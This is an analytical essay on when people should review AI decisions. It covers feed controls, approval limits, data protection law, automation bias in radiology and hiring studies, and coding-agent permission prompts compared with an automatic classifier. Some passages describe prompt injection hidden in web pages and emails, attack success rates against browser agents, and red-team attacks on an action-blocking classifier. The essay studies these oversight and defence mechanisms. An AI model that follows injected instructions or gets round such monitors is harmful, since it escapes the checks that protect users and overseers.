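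Asking a user about a single video is almost never worthwhile. Suppose she would pay 5 cents to avoid an unwanted video and €3 to avoid a question. If her answer would keep 100 such videos out of her feed over the next month, it would spare her €5 worth of annoyance, which justifies the question. The same reasoning applies to pressing a button, if the button changes what the feed shows later.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on TikTok with automated accounts. They trained accounts to receive videos on one topic, then copied the viewing history to new accounts so that each copy could react differently. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", which was close to the share for a new account.

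In ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced videos on the topic more than skipping them did. The other five showed no clear difference. The button therefore works fairly well, but TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it.

The effect often didn't last once an account started watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that resumed watching after 200 videos of skipping got significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping. This happened less often after accounts used "Not Interested".

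Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. If she has changed her mind about cooking, the feed should change too. But a person who is trying to stop gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment and still want the feed to reflect her earlier choice. Her behaviour then conflicts with her considered preference, and the feed could ask her which to follow.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), an earlier audit, also found that "Not interested" was the most effective of several ways to remove unwanted videos, but that few users had adopted it. Its automated accounts ran for less than six hours on average, so the results provide little evidence about whether the change lasts for weeks. Both audits measured what the feeds showed, not whether real users were happier with them.

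## Reviews required regardless of confidence

A firm might let an AI agent pay its invoices but require a manager to approve every payment above €2,000, however confident the agent is. A fixed trigger like this depends on what the system is about to do or whom the decision affects, and it doesn't require estimating p, h or anyone's preferences for the individual case.

Fixed triggers usually cover payments, irreversible actions (such as deleting files), actions that affect third parties (such as emailing the user's employer), and decisions with serious legal effects (such as refusing a loan). A request can also trigger a review, as when someone whose benefit claim was rejected asks for a person to look at it again.

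*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a shared approval service for all of a company's AI agents. The service can call a person when the system estimates that its confidence is low or the case is unfamiliar. Large financial impact and compliance rules can also trigger a review, regardless of those estimates.

Two separate arguments support requiring human review regardless of the AI's confidence. First, confidence estimates may be wrong where errors would do the most harm. Second, the people affected may have a claim to a hearing, or to a decision-maker who answers for the result, even when the AI is more accurate. The two arguments support different kinds of review.

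### Large losses and untested confidence

Suppose the agent is 99.99% confident that a €20,000 invoice is genuine, and a manager's review costs €5. If the confidence is accurate, the expected loss from skipping the review is €2, so the agent should pay the invoice without one.

But the firm has no good way to know that it is accurate. If the agent has paid 1,000 invoices without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence after n error-free cases is roughly 3/n. At that rate the expected loss on this invoice is €60. The firm would need about 30,000 error-free payments to support a claim of one error in 10,000.

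The firm can set its approval limit without using the agent's confidence. If it assumes that 0.3% of payments are wrong and that managers catch all of them, a review that costs €5 is worthwhile for payments above €5/0.003, or about €1,700. If managers catch only half, the limit is about €3,300. The limit should also apply to the day's total, or the agent could stay under it by splitting a purchase.

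Past records help even less against fraud. Someone who sends a false invoice will probably ask for a large sum and copy a real supplier's layout, and the agent may be confident because the invoice looks ordinary.

Nobody in this example is owed a hearing, since the firm is spending its own money. The only reason to require approval is the risk of error, and that reason weakens as evidence of accuracy builds up. After 10,000 payments without an error, the €1,700 limit could rise to about €17,000. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that a company can safely automate them. But managers may approve payments without reading them, so a record of payments that turned out to be correct is better evidence.

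### The claim to a hearing

Suppose a benefits agency has a well-tested, well-calibrated system. It refuses 1,000 claims, and 30 of the refusals are wrong. Caseworkers would judge 90% of these claims correctly, whether or not the system was right. If they reviewed every refusal, they would correct 27 of the 30 wrong ones but overturn 97 of the 970 right ones, leaving the agency with 100 errors instead of 30.

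A claimant could accept all of this and still object that nobody heard her side. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) argues that although human decision-makers make errors and have biases, we can at least demand reasons from them and hold them accountable. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that lawyers can cross-examine a person but not an algorithm. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, participants saw automated decisions as less flexible and less compassionate.

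A human decision-maker doesn't guarantee accountability, however. A caseworker who confirms a refusal may not know why the system made it, so the reasons she gives may be guesses. *Beyond Explanation* also points out that algorithms are in some ways easier to test than people. If a claimant scores 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80, a test can show exactly which changes to her file would have raised her score above the threshold. That would give her some of the accountability she wants, but she would still have nobody to persuade that the rule shouldn't apply to her.

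The agency can offer hearings without reviewing every case. Suppose 100 claimants ask for a review, including 20 of the 30 whose refusals were wrong. Caseworkers correct 18 of those 20 and wrongly overturn 8 of the other 80 refusals. That leaves 20 errors, fewer than with no review.

Requests work well as a trigger here because claimants know things about their own circumstances that others don't. If 100 claimants chosen at random had asked instead, the number of errors would have risen to about 37.

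A hearing can come after the decision, as long as the agency can still reverse it and the claimant can manage in the meantime, but the manager has to check a payment before it is made. Unlike the need for the approval limit, the claimant's entitlement to a hearing doesn't weaken as the system's record improves.

### Confirmation before a purchase

Developers of browser agents have used fixed triggers for human review since the first products. In *Introducing Operator* (January 2025), OpenAI described Operator, a browser agent that should ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. The user had to take over to enter payment details, and had to supervise the agent closely on sensitive sites such as email. OpenAI also trained Operator to decline some tasks, such as bank transactions and decisions on job applications.

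*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Anthropic, August 2025) describes a browser agent that asked users before it made a purchase, published something or shared personal data. Users could choose a more autonomous mode, but some safeguards for highly sensitive actions stayed on.

Anthropic's main worry was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email. In its tests of the autonomous mode, 23.6% of these attacks succeeded before it added safeguards and 11.2% succeeded afterward. A confidence threshold would be a poor defence, because an agent can mistake an attacker's instruction for its user's without becoming less confident.

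The errors a user can catch when confirming an action depend on the details she is shown. She can notice a wrong weekend in a hotel booking if the confirmation message lists the hotel's name, the dates, the total price and the cancellation terms, but she has almost nothing to check if the message contains only a prompt to proceed.

Requiring confirmation also differs from allowing review. In Herrmann's example of warehouse software that reorders stock, a manager must be able to review and adjust an order before it goes out, but the order doesn't have to wait for her. A confirmation requirement, like level 5 on Sheridan's scale, is stricter because the order would have to wait for her approval.

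### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

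The word "solely" limits the restriction to decisions made without human involvement. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that courts and welfare agencies usually have a person make the final decision already, so the restriction doesn't affect them. Others could avoid it by having someone rubber-stamp the output, although EU and UK regulators have said that token involvement doesn't count.

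In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant could have had no protection, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

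The ruling may also matter for shortlisting. A recruiter who signs off on the top 80 of 200 applications never looks at the other 120. If those applicants are rejected because of a vendor's score, her signature on the shortlist probably doesn't make the rejections human decisions.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise text that kept the prohibition but would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender with plenty of loan officers could therefore still use the contract exception.

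That text dates from April. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

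The UK has loosened its limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant rules took effect in February 2026, organisations may automate most decisions that significantly affect a person. They must tell her about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't specify how much a reviewer must do for her involvement to be meaningful.

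### Oversight duties and user choice

The EU AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with the necessary authority.

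*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* stresses that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. For most systems, it therefore does not set a fixed trigger for review. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for police and border authorities.

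*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 may protect people better than the wording of Article 22 seems to. Article 22 appears to require a person to take part in each decision, but that person might approve everything. Article 14 requires effective supervision, even if the supervisor sees only some of the decisions, but nobody has settled how effective it must be. The Act also calls for overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), but a person can be aware of this tendency and still over-rely on the output.

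The duties for high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending regulation, which EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* dates to 29 June 2026, postponed them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027 contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human fallback is real.

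Gig workers have more specific protection. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) explains that the EU's Platform Work Directive provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take or support, so a company can't avoid review by adding a nominal human decision-maker. The directive also says that only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

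The Digital Services Act, which already applies, gives users of recommender systems a choice instead of requiring a person to review recommendations. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. If they offer several versions of a feed, they must make it easy to switch. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling. This choice applies to the whole feed, and nobody checks particular videos for the user. The setting, like TikTok's "Not Interested" button, helps only users who find it.

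### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. His argument has four premises:

1. Policies let governments use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. People can't reliably find and correct the algorithm's errors.
3. The algorithm's flaws therefore continue to cause harm.
4. The overseer's presence still reassures the public, and it moves blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.

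He concludes that oversight requirements legitimise flawed algorithms without correcting them.

For the first premise, Green surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS because they remained free to disregard it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

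Green finds this contradictory because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. One possible answer is that a score that made no difference to Loomis's sentence might still change the outcome of a close case without being the only basis for it. But the court's own doubts about the tool's accuracy would still matter in those cases.

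Green's argument depends mostly on the second premise. He cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. He also cites evidence that US judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. But he also mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who caught many of a screening tool's errors. So the premise is a generalisation with exceptions, which matter to anyone deciding on a particular system.

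Defenders of the AI Act could reply that it requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence. Green discusses similar policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. He is not reassured, because he argues that reviewers often judge poorly when to disagree, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

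The third premise doesn't hold in every case. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. But Ana and the shortlisting system did better together than either would have done alone. A flawed system can be worth keeping if the right person handles the cases it gets wrong. Green's argument fits Ben's case better, because Ben left the system's errors in place and added more.

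To support the fourth premise, Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The case is good evidence that leaders use the human role as a defence, but weaker evidence that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad systems, since Detroit might have bought the same software without any such rule. Testing that claim would require comparing similar agencies with and without the rule.

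Green adds that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to systems that are unjust for other reasons, such as tools that expand surveillance. That is probably true, but accuracy tests and public hearings can have the same effect.

Green's argument applies mainly to reviews meant to prevent errors. Claimants have a right to be heard whether or not hearings make decisions more accurate. But a caseworker who rubber-stamps refusals isn't hearing the claimant, so Green's complaint about superficial involvement applies to these reviews too.

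### Green's alternative

Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before using it, first by showing in writing that its use is appropriate. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For other uses, whether the algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. An algorithm would count as trustworthy if it passed open tests of accuracy and fairness.

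| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |

If the agency plans to combine people and an algorithm, it would also have to show that the combination works. Green suggests experiments with laypeople first, because they are quick and cheap, then with the professionals who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the system went into use. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city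 departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes a similar idea, "structured distrust", which means building verification and challenge into every stage of a system's life. Both proposals make the institution responsible for whether oversight works, instead of relying on one reviewer's vigilance.

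Green's approach also has drawbacks. In the two mixed cases in the table, people decide alone until research shows that the algorithm helps. If the benefits agency were one of those cases, its caseworkers would make 100 errors on those 1,000 claims during the research, while the system would make 30. Green could reply that accuracy is only part of what makes a decision good when it needs discretion.

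His demand for evidence is also hard to meet when errors are rare. An experiment with a few hundred invoices might not include any real fraud, so it couldn't show whether managers would catch it. The firm could plant false invoices among the real ones and count how many the managers approve.

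## Whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations

A reviewer can catch most wrong recommendations and still cause more mistakes than she prevents. Suppose the firm plants 50 false invoices among 950 genuine ones, and its agent recommends paying all 1,000. If a manager rejects 40 of the false invoices but also 190 genuine ones, the firm makes 200 mistakes instead of the 50 it would have made without her.

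### Two rejection rates

Reviewers can rely on an AI too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the advice is better than one's own judgment. Appropriate reliance means rejecting wrong recommendations and accepting right ones, so measuring it takes two rates, the share d of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects and the share f of right ones that she rejects.

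| Manager | False invoices rejected, of 50 | Genuine invoices rejected, of 950 | Right decisions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Rarely objects | 5 (d = 10%) | 2 (f = 0.2%) | 953 |
| Distrusts the agent | 40 (d = 80%) | 190 (f = 20%) | 800 |
| Objects selectively | 35 (d = 70%) | 10 (f = 1%) | 975 |

When the choice is simply yes or no, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. The chance of a right decision after the review is then

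h = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

This is higher than p only if d/f is higher than p/(1 − p). If the agent is right 95% of the time, a manager must reject wrong recommendations at more than 19 times the rate at which she rejects right ones. If it is right 99% of the time, she must do so at more than 99 times the rate. The required ratio is lower when accepting a wrong recommendation costs more than rejecting a right one. If paying a false invoice costs ten times as much as holding up a genuine one, the ratio falls from 19 to 1.9.

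A low d does not prove automation bias. A manager may approve a forged invoice because the forgery is perfect, and she would then have approved it without the agent's advice too. Showing bias requires comparing these decisions with ones people make without the recommendation. In hiring, it may not be clear which recommendations were wrong, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to establish whether bias influenced an overseer.

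### Rare errors and lost practice

Real errors are often much rarer than planted ones. If one invoice in 2,000 is false and a manager reviews 40 a day, she sees a false one about every 50 working days. For every other invoice, a careful check leads to the same decision as a glance. If the careful check takes two minutes longer, she spends about 67 extra hours of checking per false invoice.

Some overreliance may therefore come from people deciding that checking isn't worth the effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues this from five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. The researchers varied the effort and benefits of checking the AI's answer, and found situations in which explanations reduced overreliance, whereas earlier studies had mostly found that explanations made no difference. Like the recruiter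 who decides when to reread an application, the manager will probably check less often than the firm would want.

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not automate. The operator has to monitor the system, which is tiring, and take over when it fails. But because the system does the routine work, the operator no longer practises the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation than before.

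For example, a recruiter who has spent two years reading a system's rankings may have become worse at judging the applications themselves. Her h would then be lower than when the firm bought the system, especially on the unusual applications that the system handles poorly. The firm could have her assess some applications without seeing the ranking, which would keep her in practice and provide the record of unaided decisions that a deferral system needs.

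### Radiologists with misleading suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong advice affects radiologists' ratings. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table covers the last 40 mammograms, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

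| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also rejected nearly one in five of the correct suggestions, a kind of mistake the paper's title doesn't mention. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy, which is better than the two less experienced groups did.

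As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists' performance without AI. If the 12 misleading cases were harder, some of the drop would have occurred even without AI. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would also be a poor product, and radiologists might learn to distrust it with longer use.

A smaller experiment, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, includes the missing comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham had ten people read mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, and the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them. On those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to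 39% with the AI. This is much stronger evidence of automation bias, because the readers had caught many of these cancers on their own.

The AI raised false alarms in 14 other cases. In these cases, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy patients with the AI, compared with 21% without it. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them. In one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six without the AI to two with it.

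In both groups of cases, readers recalled fewer patients in the second round. Some of the fall in sensitivity could therefore come from a general shift towards fewer recalls rather than from trusting the AI about each image. Eye-tracking gives some support for readers having looked less carefully, but the differences were small. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it.

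The two studies most directly tested different types of error. A radiologist who follows a wrong rating makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a tumour because the AI did not mark it makes an error of omission. Omissions may be harder to prevent, because the screen shows nothing for the radiologist to question.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 participants. The first showed the AI's advice only on request, the second had people decide before seeing it and then let them change their answer, and the third made them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation alongside the advice did.

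However, people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might therefore let more errors through. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the reviewers who need help most.

*Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez, 2023) measured how long people took to make decisions. Participants played doctors choosing a medicine for each sick alien, using a list of symptoms and rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 30% and a wrong one 10%. A second-best choice earned half a point. Without advice, participants scored 80% and took 66 seconds per alien.

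| When the advice appeared | Change in score | Change in time | Same answer as the AI when it was wrong or second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the participant answered | −0.5 points | −13 seconds | 48% |
| After the participant answered | +9 points | +9 seconds | 14% |

Participants who answered first never switched to a wrong or second-best recommendation, so the 14% must be cases in which they had already chosen that medicine. Some of the 48% would therefore probably have occurred without any advice, and the effect of showing the advice first is closer to the difference between the two figures, 34 percentage points.

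The AI alone would have scored about 79%, so people who answered first and then saw its advice did better than either people or the AI alone. They gained 17 points on hard questions but only two on easy ones, and the extra time was about the same for both. A system that can distinguish hard questions from easy ones should ask for the person's own answer first only on the hard ones. These were pilot studies with 15 to 20 people each, and Swaroop and colleagues reported no significance tests. They also cite research suggesting that experts may pay less attention to advice after working out their own answer, which would make them miss good recommendations as well as bad ones.

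Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes up time the AI was supposed to save. A recruiter who judged all 200 applications before seeing the system's list would save no reading time, but she could still do this for a sample or for the applications around the cutoff.

A less demanding option is to give only part of the explanation for a suggestion and let the reader work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper, tested this in two studies, one in which 264 people found shortest paths through networks and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. But researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

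### Professionals overseeing a biased system

Overseers in hiring and lending have to notice discrimination as well as the kind of factual errors the radiologists were looking for. To test whether they do, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

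The applicants were real people whose performance the researchers had measured. A group of 528 Italians and Germans had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

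Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

This warning made no apparent difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

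Even this weak influence changed who benefited. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. So overseers can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias if they don't reject the discriminatory part.

The experiment is a harsh test in one respect, because professionals who wanted to avoid discriminating might have had to give up some pay. They were working for money, and the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one, according to the researchers' accuracy figures. But real recruiters face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when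 to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people's choices closely followed biased advice. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The researchers simulated the suggestions based on an earlier study of three common AI systems. People may have followed the advice so readily because four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so they could follow a biased suggestion without picking a weaker candidate over a stronger one. Such choices are common in shortlisting, where many applicants near the cutoff are about equally good.

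### Permission prompts in coding agents

Users of coding agents often review recommendations. Before an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs a command it has chosen, it may show a permission prompt, which is a recommendation that the user approves or rejects. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

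The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations. Suppose a user is asked to approve 1,000 commands, 20 of which are harmful, and she rejects 30. If the 30 include all 20 harmful ones, she has stopped every harmful command and rejected only 1% of the harmless ones. If they include none, she has stopped no harmful commands and only delayed the work. The approval rate is 97% in both cases. If only one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands.

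Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but users can also reject a sound plan because they want something different. A plan lets them use what they know about their own goals, which a single command often doesn't.

The 97% also excludes commands that run without a prompt because users have turned prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

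Experienced users of an AI agent more often let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with around 9% for experienced users.

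Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead monitoring the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every command has little need to interrupt. But Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from others from the start.

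Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help. So a higher interruption rate shows that users are paying some attention, but not how many harmful actions they notice. Users may also interrupt after a harmful command has already run.

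### Automatic review compared with people

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

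The clearest evidence is an experiment that measured d directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

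Testers also got worse as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

These figures help to show whether a person should review the commands of the agent that maintains a company's servers, where the expected loss was €100 per command and each review cost €5. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands would save an average of €13.60 per review, which is more than the review costs. One who caught 5% would save only enough to cover the review, so blocking any harmless commands would make it a net loss.

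The reviewer's value falls much further if an automatic check is already in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that the classifier let through. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. For the company with the servers, adding a person to the classifier would save about 57 cents per command and cost €5.

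But Anthropic reports only one of the two rates, omitting f, the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked or the testers rejected. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't show how many were justified.

The testers were also working on code that was not their own, and they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed. Developers might look more carefully at commands that could delete their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so the direction of the error is uncertain. The error would have to be very large to explain the whole 75-point gap.

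Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval by people, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

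This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in and may have chosen differently for risky tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it allowed just as much harm.

The remaining tests that Anthropic describes in detail had no human reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. These results are evidence about auto mode's safety, but they don't show that it is better than a human reviewer.

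All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and it covers only coding. In an October update, Anthropic said it would soon make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on several plans. Users of those apps may be approving emails or purchases, where they often have information the classifier lacks, such as whether they meant to invite a particular person.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use). The experiment gives little evidence about such reviews, because an engineer who checks one planned change to a system she knows well has more information than the testers had and hasn't just approved 50 other commands.

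## Measuring what an intervention changed

Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions was weak evidence because users had chosen which mode to work in. A company that checks its own records to see whether human review helps has the same problem, because reviewed cases usually differ from unreviewed ones.

### Why reviewed cases look worse

Suppose an AI assistant makes 1,000 hotel bookings and flags the 200 with the lowest confidence for users to check. The final choice is right for 75% of the checked bookings and 90% of the others. The checked bookings were harder to begin with, so their lower accuracy doesn't show that checking did harm. If the assistant alone would have got 60% of those 200 right, the checks increased the number of correct bookings by 30.

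*Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes a similar problem in the courts. Judges may be more likely to detain defendants with a criminal record before trial, and courts may also be more likely to convict them. In a simple comparison of detained and released defendants, detention would then appear to cause convictions that have more to do with the record.

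Comparing only cases with the same confidence score removes some of this bias, but not the part that comes from private information, such as the traveller's plan to visit her cousin in Lisbon.

The problem is much smaller when researchers can find out the right answer regardless of who made the decision. For example, a researcher can look again at a wildlife photograph and score both the AI's answer and the person's.

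### Selective labels

A recruiter's decisions are harder to score. Suppose she moves the applicant at rank 95 onto the shortlist and drops the one at rank 70. If the new applicant does well, the firm finds out, but it never learns how the applicant she dropped would have done, so it can't tell whether the override was an improvement.

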